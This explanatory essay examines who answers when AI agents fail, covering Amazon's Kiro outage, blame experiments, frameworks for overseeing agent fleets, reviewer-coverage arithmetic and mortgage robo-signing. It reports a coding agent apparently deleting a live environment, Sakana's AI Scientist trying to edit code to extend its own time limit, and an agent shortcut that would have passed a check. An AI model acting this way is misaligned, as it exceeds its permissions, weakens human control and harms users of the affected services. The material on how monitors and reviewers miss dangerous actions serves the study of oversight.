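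In its public statement, Amazon blamed the December outage on "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. The problem was a "misconfigured role" (a role is a set of permissions that a company grants to a person or program), and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. It said that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also told the *Financial Times* that AI's involvement was a "coincidence" and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

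Amazon is right that an agent can delete only what its permissions allow. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, says in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that nobody should have had that much access to live systems without peer review, whether or not they used AI. If Kiro had lacked the permission, or had needed to wait for a second person's review, a bad plan would have done no damage.

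"Coincidence" is harder to defend. A conventional tool deletes an environment when somebody tells it to, whereas Kiro, by the employees' account, was given a problem and chose deletion as the solution. Gizmodo concedes that a person could have made the same mistake, but points out that an agent reportedly made this one. The difference also affects which permissions are safe. Experienced engineers with too much access usually leave most of it unused because they know what would break. An agent may use any of it, so a role that has caused no trouble for years can become dangerous when an agent inherits it.

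The employees' account has gaps too. The sources are anonymous, and it isn't clear whether any of them was operating Kiro at the time. We also don't know what the engineer asked Kiro to do. If the engineer told it to rebuild the environment, Kiro's choice was much less independent than the report implies. Amazon could have clarified this, but it neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted anything, according to TechTarget.

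### Who had set the permissions

Amazon hasn't said who configured the role. This is a serious omission because three safeguards could have prevented the outage, and different people probably controlled them.

The first was the role, which determined what Kiro could access. In a large company, an administrator or a central team usually assigns roles. The second was Kiro's configuration. AWS told CRN (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*) that users choose which actions Kiro can take and that by default it asks for authorisation before any action. The engineer may well have controlled that setting. The third was the rule on peer review, which managers normally set.

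"Broader permissions than expected" suggests that the engineer's access surprised someone at Amazon, but not that the engineer had arranged it. An engineer who knew the role was too broad and turned off the authorisation requests would meet both conditions for blame, control and knowledge. An engineer who was given the role by someone else, and who approved a step without clearly understanding its effect, would deserve much less blame. Amazon's phrase "user error" applies equally to both.

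After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and, according to The Decoder, trained its staff. The Decoder thinks these steps are hard to square with the claim that the user was at fault. But a company can respond to one person's mistake by making it harder to repeat, and Amazon says it tries to learn from every incident, however small. Still, a missing review requirement is a fault in how a company organises work, and no individual engineer could have fixed it for everyone. Amazon presented the new rule as an added safeguard and still gave "user error" as the cause.

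Amazon also hasn't said how many changes each reviewer will have to check, or how much time they will have. A rule alone may not achieve much. TechTarget cites a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers in which 96 percent didn't trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it to the project. SonarSource benefits from this finding because it sells a tool for scanning code, but the gap is large. Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, objects in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. Quinn doesn't show how many of them could have reviewed code, and the October 2025 cuts fell mostly on middle managers.

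### Was the engineer a moral crumple zone?

The case closely fits Elish's description in one respect, because Amazon attributed the failure to a person and defended the technology, which it sells. It had also been pushing employees to use that technology, so an engineer who handed a task to Kiro was doing what the company wanted. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use and were tracking adoption.

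In other respects, the Kiro outage doesn't fit the idea of a moral crumple zone. Amazon never named the engineer, and none of the coverage mentions a dismissal or other punishment. Unlike the early coverage of Three Mile Island, most headlines about Kiro in February 2026 blamed the AI tool or mocked Amazon for blaming its staff. Timing may be part of the reason, as it was with the Therac-25. The outage was small, and reporters learned of it two months later from people inside the company who had their own view of what had gone wrong.

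Amazon doesn't always blame its users. In October 2025 a more serious AWS outage lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, and the company attributed it to a bug in its automation software. Quinn considers AWS excellent at admitting ordinary failures and argues that it becomes defensive only when someone mentions AI. This is plausible, but two outages are too few to establish it, and they may have had different causes.

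### Bad advice from an old wiki

Amazon soon had a second dispute of this kind, this time about its retail website, which had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. In one of them, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours, and Fortune (2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained to the tracking service Downdetector.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document for a meeting about the outages. The first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents that had begun the previous year. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff that safeguards for using generative AI weren't yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction"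 for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again used the term "user error", but added that its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have. It denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI, and said that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its initial claims.

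This engineer had more control than someone whose agent deletes an environment, because the AI only gave advice, which the engineer could have checked before acting on it. But an employee who asks the company's own tool about company systems has some reason to believe the answer, and somebody else had let the wiki go out of date. The pilots in Elish and Hwang's history were in a similar position when an autopilot gave them wrong information.

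Amazon's second explanation is fairer than its first because it includes a failure of the company's systems. But Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is weak, because the engineer was following an AI tool's bad advice. The deleted line is harder to interpret, since an editor may have removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. If it was accurate, the people at the meeting lost a reason to look beyond the engineers.

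### Workers who answer for an AI's decisions

Unlike the Amazon engineers, whose actions contributed to the failure, some workers have to answer for decisions in which they took no part. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States about AI systems they had used for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare and five in finance. The other five, grouped under management by the researchers, ranged from restaurant crew to a recruiting director and used systems that assigned their work or recommended what to do. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace, where they demonstrated the system.

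The researchers compared who made each decision with who had to justify it or bear its consequences. They use the term **accountability-authority asymmetry** for cases where workers remain accountable for outcomes even though some or all of the authority to decide has shifted to an AI system.

The five finance workers were the clearest example. Automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and the workers had to tell the customers. One banker said of rejected customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. The officer could do little more than apologise. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system had missed this context, but it gave them few ways to add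 it or to change the result.

By the traditional test, these workers deserved no blame for a bad decision, because they could neither see the reasons for it nor change it. The consequences for them were also fairly mild, since they faced awkward conversations with customers rather than lawsuits or criminal convictions. But those conversations were a routine part of the job, whereas most operators never have a major accident.

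Workers in the management group faced a different kind of pressure. They could sometimes reject the AI's recommendation, but the recruiting director said that once the system had made one, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". Someone who approves the work of many agents could easily be in the same position. They can approve an action without explanation, but rejecting it means delay and perhaps an argument with colleagues. Yet if an action they approved later causes harm, the main reason for holding them responsible is that they could have rejected it.

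The healthcare workers, by contrast, made the final decision and were accountable for it, and overriding the AI was an accepted part of their work. Using AI therefore doesn't have to separate authority from accountability.

The researchers recruited their sixteen participants through university mailing lists and flyers, so the study can't show how common the problem is. The finding about answering for an AI's decisions depends mainly on the five participants in finance. Their underwriting systems were also simpler than Kiro, because they issued decisions rather than planning and carrying out a series of actions. Lee and colleagues mention another study, closer to the position of a fleet's supervisor, in which frontline supervisors were accountable for outcomes they could neither fully understand nor contest.

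### What managers expect

A Wharton survey reported in October 2026 found managers divided over who should answer for an AI system's failures, and many said it was unclear who should be held responsible as companies give AI more autonomy, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*. The survey is probably the one behind Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), an annual study that for the first time compared leaders' views with those of entry- and mid-level employees. Earlier studies were no more consistent, and gave answers that included the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board, according to Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*.

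PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* reports that Wiles, who has commented on the experiment that presented AI to managers as an "employee", expects whoever owns the agent to be blamed. If managers are as unsure as the Wharton survey suggests, an organisation that puts a person's name in a register may decide by default who is blamed, before anyone has discussed whether that person could have prevented a failure.

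### Experiments on blame

An employer has interests to protect when it explains a failure, but experiments can show how people without a stake divide the blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which such people did not always blame the human. Participants, recruited online in the UK and the US, read a short story in which someone lost money because of hacked bank accounts, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

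In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to generate money. The user didn't mention hacking, and the AI chose that method by itself. On average, participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and the user 45. They also thought the AI had done more to cause the loss and had been better able to foresee it.

Later experiments varied who chose the goal and who chose the method. The table shows the average blame in each version.

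| What happened in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The human asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the human to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money and the human chose to hack | 94 | About 25 |
| The human asked for money, a language model planned the hacking and an agentic tool did it | 28 | 70 for the model, 79 for the tool |

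Participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the harmful method, so an agent's own bad choice reduces the blame on a person who gave it a reasonable task. But they blamed humans more than the AI for the same choice. A human who decided to hack accounts received 94 points of blame, and an AI that made the same decision received 74.

The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so participants could blame the AI more without blaming the user less. Users who had asked only for money still received 45 to 50 points when the story involved just them and one AI system. Their scores hardly changed when the AI also picked the goal. Participants apparently held users partly responsible for harm they hadn't requested, although we can't tell from the experiments whether a court or an employer would do the same.

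Another experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the user made an innocent request and then left the system unsupervised, while the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the problem. Participants saw the developer as a major cause, and their ratings of the user were significantly lower than in the version without a developer. Their view of the AI barely changed. Investigators who consider only the user and the agent may therefore blame the user more than those who also examine what the developer did.

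These results don't fully apply to an office. The AI in the stories committed an obvious crime, whereas a real agent is more likely to delete the wrong files while trying to do its job. The user was an ordinary person with no employer and no recorded duty to supervise. Real blame also has practical consequences, and an AI system can't pay damages or lose its job. Carro and Lagnado mention the families of two American teenagers who died by suicide after becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. The families blame the chatbots but are suing the companies that made them. If an employee's name were attached to an agent, people in a similar position could direct their anger at that employee as well as the company.

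Earlier experiments had mixed results. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a driver and an automated car had both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more. That supports Elish's idea and resembles what happened to Vasquez in Tempe. But Carro and Lagnado cite two other studies of automated vehicles, from 2021 and 2025, in which people blamed the systems more than the humans. They also cite a healthcare study in which people blamed both similarly, and an agricultural one in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision. Blame seems to depend on the setting, on who made which mistake and on how independent the machine appears.

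Courts may judge a person more harshly when there is evidence that a machine was right. In a study by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality on a scan if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too. A supervisor of AI agents could face the same problem. If monitoring software raises hundreds of alerts a day and one proves correct, a lawyer can show the court that single alert, and the jury may not appreciate how many others the supervisor had to deal with.

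None of these experiments put one person in charge of many agents. The closest is in the last row of the table, where Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model and a tool. The user's blame fell to 28, from 50 when the story described a single AI system. If that pattern holds for fleets, a supervisor might receive less blame as the number of agents grows, the opposite of what we would expect from a moral crumple zone. But two parts of one system carrying out one request are very different from fifty agents doing separate jobs. Participants might also have blamed the user much more if they had learned that the user had formally accepted responsibility for every agent, which nobody in the story had done.

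## Testing whether one person can oversee the fleet

Before anything fails, an organisation can check whether the person it has named to oversee the agents knows enough, can see enough of the work and has the power to intervene. It can then work out whether that person has enough time to do the job. Both checks are necessary. Peter Nielsen had the authority to redirect either aircraft over Überlingen, but he was doing two people's work. An investigator can run the same checks after a failure if the organisation kept records of what the person could see and do at the time.

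### What oversight requires

In their primer for Data & Society, Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh divide effective oversight into four components. Knowledge means understanding what an agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means following its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its results. Control means directing and limiting it, for example by restricting the data it can reach. Intervention means stepping in soon enough to pause, correct, reverse or shut down its work.

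Intervention depends on the other components, because a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Builders of the agent systems that Passi and Singh observed mostly provided ways to intervene, and sometimes to control, and gave less attention to knowledge and observation. One reason is that adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done.

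Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a similar but more philosophical list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. On their account, a person needs causal power (the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects) and epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would reduce it). The person also needs self-control (the ability to decide on an action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). Causal power corresponds roughly to control and intervention in Passi and Singh's primer, and epistemic access to knowledge and observation. The primer's list has no counterpart to self-control or fitting intentions.

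Sterz and colleagues also argue that someone is morally responsible for a risk if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. These are the traditional conditions of control and knowledge, with control divided into causal power and self-control. If they are right, testing whether a person can oversee a fleet also tests whether we could fairly blame that person for its failures. The exception is the fourth condition for oversight, good intentions, because a supervisor who deliberately lets harmful actions through is useless as an overseer but still responsible. All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough.

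A more recent framework is easier to use in an investigation because its questions are narrower. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask whether the relevant information was available to the overseer, whether the overseer could notice it, whether they interpreted it correctly, whether they were able to act, and whether the action was feasible in the circumstances. Each question tests for a different fault. At Three Mile Island, the operators noticed the reading from the full tank but misinterpreted it. Nielsen could have interpreted the radar correctly, but he was looking at another screen.

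Gaube and colleagues treat real-time monitoring by a person as only one layer of oversight. Developers should also study the system's performance over weeks and redesign it, and compliance staff should enforce rules and contracts. They warn that real-time monitoring may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents. If they are right, a company whose only safeguard is one named person watching fifty agents relies on the layer least likely to work.

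### Knowledge

Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a team of biologists and computer scientists who test agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The laboratory averages the speeds for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and would have passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it went through the agent's steps.

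A reviewer who didn't know the laboratory's method could have read the same steps and seen nothing wrong. Someone supervising fifty agents on different jobs needs this kind of knowledge for every job, which is a reason to assign each person agents that do similar work.

The overseer's knowledge can also fade. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay competent through practice, and that an agent takes over that practice. It suggests asking whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. That test may be too strict, since a company director can oversee an accountant without being able to prepare the accounts, but the question is easy to ask.

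A better test would be to plant errors in a sample of the agents' work and count how many the person finds. The person doesn't meet the knowledge condition if they miss most of the errors even with plenty of time, or can't explain how a correct result should have been reached. A training certificate wouldn't show whether they meet it.

### Observation

A complete record of an agent's work can be nearly as unhelpful as no record at all. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read.

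The laboratory's lead researcher used a shortcut of his own. When an agent analysed how flies walk, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot took moments to check, but it couldn't reveal every mistake. For example, one of the agents' programming languages counts from zero and another from one, so an agent moving data between them could attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot would still look plausible.

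Many people who work with agents have less information than this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Only 20 percent logged or audited what the agents did, and 58 percent found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. The respondents were volunteers, mostly in North America, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

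To test observation, an organisation can pick an action an agent took the day before and ask the named person to find out what happened and why. The condition fails if there is no record, if the person cannot access it, or if finding the answer takes hours. It also fails if warnings usually arrive after the action they concern.

### Control and intervention

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for actions that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections that the organisation ignores by default. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options. For example, a supervisor who would miss a deadline by halting an agent still has the power to halt it.

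Limits on agents can be pseudo-options too, because a limit offers no protection if the agent can change it. When the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, it set a time limit on experiments. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

People may notice when their choices don't matter. In an oversight experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants with a meaningful choice. Supervisors can misjudge how much power they have, but if one says that nothing they do affects the agents, the organisation has good reason to check.

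A person who notices a problem and has the power to act may still let it pass, so noticing an error is weak evidence that someone will act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. The experts often recognised that an assessment was wrong but rarely revised their own ratings.

The most direct test of intervention is a drill in which someone issues a false warning and times how long the named person takes to stop the agent. The person cannot intervene effectively if an agent could finish deleting a database in that time, if stopping an agent requires another manager's permission, or if managers routinely overrule the person's refusals. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that the person approves requests carelessly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that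 users of Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless.

### Attention and intentions

Sterz and colleagues illustrate a lack of self-control with someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. In their view, this person is not effective and is not morally responsible while inattentive. It is hard to decide, though, what a normal person could have managed. Rafaela Vasquez's job was also dull, but streaming a television show is more of a choice than daydreaming.

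Many developers who carefully review the code their agents write are less careful when an agent asks for permission to act. Wu and colleagues found that 64 percent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, the figure was still 61 percent. Reviewing code and approving actions are separate tasks, and an action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the code.

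Developers who knew of the danger weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might be more likely both to hear of problems and to approve actions without close review. But developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, as were those who checked how the code handled unusual cases.

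Approval records can show when attention has failed. Approving a complicated action in a second or two is suspicious, and so is approving a batch just before the end of a shift. Intentions are harder to observe, so it makes more sense to look for conflicts of interest in the job. An engineer whose targets depend on how much the agents produce has a reason not to stop them. If the organisation has made no allowance for the delay that stopping them causes, it is doubtful that the engineer meets the condition on intentions.

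### How much one person can review

A person can meet every condition for any single agent and still have too many agents to oversee. Suppose 50 agents each take 40 consequential actions a day, a proper review takes 3 minutes, and the named person has 6 hours a day for reviewing. That person can review 120 of the 2,000 daily actions, so coverage, the share of consequential actions that the person properly reviews, is 6 percent.

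Reviewers also miss things. Suppose the detection rate is 70 percent, meaning that the person catches 70 percent of the errors among the actions they review. If they choose actions at random, they catch 70 percent of 6 percent, or 4.2 percent of all errors. In general:

coverage = minutes available ÷ (minutes per review × agents × actions per agent)

share of errors caught = share of errors among the reviewed actions × detection rate

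When actions are selected for review at random, the share of errors that get reviewed equals the share of actions reviewed. A person who can pick out the riskiest actions catches more. If the riskiest 6 percent of actions contain half of all errors, and the person notices 70 percent of the errors they review, they catch 35 percent of all errors, more than eight times as many as they would by reviewing a random 6 percent. The other half of the errors still go unreviewed, however attentive the person is.

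Reviewing all 2,000 actions would leave 10.8 seconds for each. If the person spent the full 3 minutes on every action, they could oversee only three agents and would still miss 30 percent of the errors. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, with random selection throughout.

| Change to the example | Actions reviewed a day | Coverage | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 6% | 4.2% |
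| 10 agents instead of 50 | 120 | 30% | 21% |
| 20 consequential actions per agent instead of 40 | 120 | 12% | 8.4% |
| 2 hours for reviewing instead of 6 | 40 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 minute per review instead of 3, with the same detection rate | 360 | 18% | 12.6% |
| A detection rate of 100% instead of 70% | 120 | 6% | 6% |

Better reviewing makes the least difference, because even a perfect reviewer can't catch errors in actions they never look at. Predicting risk well matters far more. If the riskiest 6 percent of actions held 80 percent of the errors, the person would catch 56 percent of all errors, but if those actions held only 20 percent, the person would catch 14 percent. An organisation that claims to review by risk should therefore check what share of past errors were in the actions it had marked as risky.

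### Replacing the assumptions

Both the 3 minutes and the 70 percent are somewhat optimistic. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. Participants took an average of 3.9 minutes per answer with the agent's usual record of its steps, and 3.7 minutes with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published figures imply that they recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 percent) with each display.

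If each review takes 3.9 minutes and a reviewer catches 54 percent of the errors in the actions reviewed, the person in the example could review about 93 actions a day, or 4.6 percent of the total. Random review would catch 2.5 percent of all errors, and the person could fully review the work of only two agents. The time and detection rate are rough substitutes because the study was small, participants had a soft limit of five minutes, and checking an answer assembled from several websites may take longer than checking a single command.

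The new display also made participants more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the usual record. A supervisor's confidence is therefore poor evidence of how often they catch errors.

Other studies found lower detection rates. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44 percent of the planted errors overall, with rates from 29 to 55 percent depending on the size of the error. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of science done by groups of agents, describes two trials of human peer reviewers. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and in the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Anthropic tested how well people screen Claude Code's permission requests. The testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, according to the software vendor Hyrax.

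The next table puts these rates into the original example, with 120 reviews a day.

| Source of the detection rate | Detection rate | Errors caught, random 6% reviewed | Errors caught, riskiest 6% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 70% | 4.2% | 35% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, agents' answers | 54% | 3.2% | 27% |
| *EduPanel*, AI assessments of teaching videos | 44% | 2.6% | 22% |
| *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, scientific peer review | 29–33% | 1.7–2.0% | 14–17% |
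| Anthropic, dangerous commands | 13.6% | 0.8% | 7% |

The Anthropic figure needs particular care because the company was arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and so had an interest in showing that people do badly. People also tend to answer such requests quickly, so the figure probably reflects glancing at every action more than a three-minute review. A supervisor who glanced at all 2,000 actions and caught 13.6 percent of the errors would catch about three times as many as careful random review would.

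*Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests why many brief checks can sometimes catch more errors than a few thorough ones. In its experiment, an AI model checked drafts of company financial figures and could look up the original accounts. It caught none of the faulty drafts without a lookup, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. At those rates, using nine lookups on a single faulty draft would catch one error, while using one on each of nine faulty drafts would catch about three. The experiment didn't test people, who need some time just to understand what they are looking at, and 10.8 seconds may be too little for that.

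False alarms also take up the reviewer's time. The experts in *EduPanel* wrongly objected to 10 percent of correct assessments. If 1 percent of the agents' actions were errors, a reviewer who performed as they did would raise about 12 false alarms in 120 random reviews and catch a real error only about every second day.

The number of consequential actions is harder to measure. Anthropic studied its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8 percent of tool calls, the individual operations agents carry out through software, were irreversible, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. This low share is the best argument for large fleets. If the named person reviewed only irreversible actions, 120 reviews a day would cover 15,000 tool calls, or 300 for each of fifty agents. But a reversible action can still do damage, as the 13-hour Kiro outage suggests.

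Real fleets may also be smaller than fifty. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to. One person in the example could fully review about that many, but Kai doesn't try to. He selects by risk, leaving most approvals to the automatic check and reviewing each action himself when the work affects other teams.

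### Fatigue and shared errors

The calculation assumes the last review of the day is as good as the first. In Anthropic's test, people blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If the assumed 70 percent catch rate fell in the same proportion after the fiftieth review, the day's average would be about 41 percent, and random review would catch 2.5 percent of errors instead of 4.2. Fatigue would also remove most of the advantage of glancing at every request, since nearly all of the 2,000 would come after the fiftieth.

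It also doesn't account for agents making the same mistake. Agents built on one model and given the same instructions are likely to share errors. Suppose all fifty misread an instruction once in the same day. A random 6 percent sample would almost certainly include at least one of these actions, so a person with a 70 percent chance of recognising this kind of mistake would have about a 67 percent chance of discovering it, compared with 4.2 percent for an error that only one agent makes once. A person who can't recognise the mistake would miss it however many times it appeared in the sample. Even if the person does discover it, most of the agents may already have acted on it by then.

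Shared errors also limit what AI reviewers can add. An automatic check that blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands did far better than the people in Anthropic's test, and a large fleet probably needs one, but it still let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through. Adding more checkers may not help much, because models trained on similar data tend to miss the same things. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was equivalent to only about two independent votes once researchers accounted for shared errors. The named person therefore also has to oversee the checkers and know what they tend to miss.

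Some failures are visible only across many actions. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students who need supervision. A reviewer who checked each refusal separately could approve them all without making a mistake, and would see the problem only by looking at the whole week.

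### Limits set beforehand

Baum and colleagues conclude that people should exercise much of their control before an agent starts. Reviewing each action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and reviewing the overall results comes too late to prevent some harms. They want the person in charge to write down what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to a human. The person then inspects the results and revises these instructions. Passi and Singh call this kind of control "steering".

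Such limits can increase the share of hard-to-undo actions that one person reviews by more than any realistic amount of extra reviewing would. Suppose that narrower permissions and reliable backups made nine in ten of the 2,000 consequential actions impossible or easy to undo. The person could then review 120 of the remaining 200, or 60 percent, and would catch 42 percent of the errors in those 200 even if they chose which actions to review at random. However, the agents may no longer be able to do some of the work the organisation wanted them for.

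Writing good limits is difficult. In Passi and Singh's study, scientists disagreed about how much of the method to put in an agent's instructions. Brief instructions left the agent to guess, while detailed ones required the scientists to do much of the thinking first. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions and cost more to run with detailed ones. A person overseeing fifty agents on different jobs would have to make this choice for each one.

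The control a supervisor exercises beforehand also changes what they can be responsible for. A supervisor who gave an agent permission to delete live systems can't excuse themselves by saying they never saw the deletion. Baum and colleagues go further, arguing that the person in charge must answer for harm their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. Answering here means explaining and justifying one's conduct, but not necessarily accepting blame. Someone who set sensible limits and checked the results can give a good answer. Blame is appropriate only when a person can neither justify nor excuse what they did.

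The philosopher David Shoemaker's work suggests the objection that nobody can answer for a harm they had no chance to foresee or respond to when it happened. Baum and colleagues reply that the person had an earlier chance, when they decided what precautions to take. This reply is persuasive for someone who made those decisions. It also sets a demanding standard for a supervisor of fifty agents, who could owe explanations for thousands of actions a day, having seen at most a few of them.

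Baum and colleagues hold that the provider must answer if a supervisor sets reasonable limits and the system fails to enforce them. They also accept that an employer may dictate much of what a supervisor can write into the limits, and they leave aside systems in which agents negotiate with one another. Their argument depends on the supervisor having had an earlier chance to act, which a named person did not have if they could neither change the agents' permissions nor refuse to run them.

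## What happened when people signed thousands of decisions

A supervisor who approved all 2,000 of a fleet's consequential actions in a day would have 10.8 seconds for each. People were signing decisions at about that speed long before AI agents existed. In the US mortgage industry, employees signed sworn statements about loans whose files they had not read. This practice, called robo-signing, became a national scandal in 2010. At the health insurer Cigna, doctors signed refusals to pay that software had prepared in batches.

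### Robo-signing

In many US states, a lender has to go to court before it can take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying. It usually asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and supports the request with an affidavit, a written statement made under oath. In an affidavit of personal knowledge, the signer states facts about the loan, such as how much the borrower owes, and swears to know them first-hand, normally from having checked the lender's records. The judge can't watch anyone check the records, so the signer's claim to know the facts first-hand is the main reason to believe them.

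Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, part of the company later renamed Ally. According to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee’s Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*, he was responsible for reviewing 10,000 foreclosure cases a month and admitted under oath that he never read the paperwork. Had he spent 21 eight-hour days a month on nothing else, he would have had about one minute per case. If a proper check took ten minutes, he could have completed about 1,000 a month, and GMAC would have needed nine more people for the rest.

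Stephan described the process in *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), his sworn testimony in a Maine foreclosure case. His 14-person team printed documents submitted by outside lawyers, filled in the blanks, stamped names on them and sent them back after he had signed. Signing was his only part in the foreclosures. Another team lead had trained him for three days, without written materials. When the homeowner's lawyer, Thomas Cox, showed him an affidavit from ten months earlier, Stephan recognised his signature but couldn't remember signing it. He had sworn in it that the loan's records were under his "custody and control". He could look up loans on GMAC's computer system, but he wasn't sure where the paper records were. He believed they were in GMAC's Iowa office, in Minnesota or with one of the company's custodians.

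Lawyers in Florida and New Jersey had questioned Stephan in the previous six months. Cox wanted to go further and had told a colleague he would expose GMAC's process, according to a press account quoted in emptywheel's *How Much More Foreclosure Fraud Is Under Seal?*. Before the questioning began, a lawyer for GMAC and the mortgage company Fannie Mae asked Cox to agree to use the transcript only in that case, but he refused. A few weeks later, Cox told the court that Stephan did not have the personal knowledge or the custody of documents that he had sworn to. After the admission became public, Ally halted evictions in 23 states.

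GMAC called the problem a "procedural error" in a statement reproduced in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*. It said its internal review had found no misstatements about loan balances, missed payments or the validity of mortgages. It acknowledged that employees had signed without direct personal knowledge and without a notary, an official who certifies signatures, in the room. A company's review of its own files is weak evidence that the loan figures were right, and even if they were, employees had sworn to knowledge they didn't have.

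Stephan was both a victim of this arrangement and a participant in it. GMAC decided how many affidavits one person would sign, and nobody could have checked that many. The trade magazine's headline blamed the "robo-signer", but according to the blog Musings of a Passing Stranger (2010), which quotes his testimony, Stephan had followed company policy. Still, he knew he hadn't opened the records, and he could have understood them because he had worked in collections and foreclosures since 1992 and knew the computer system.

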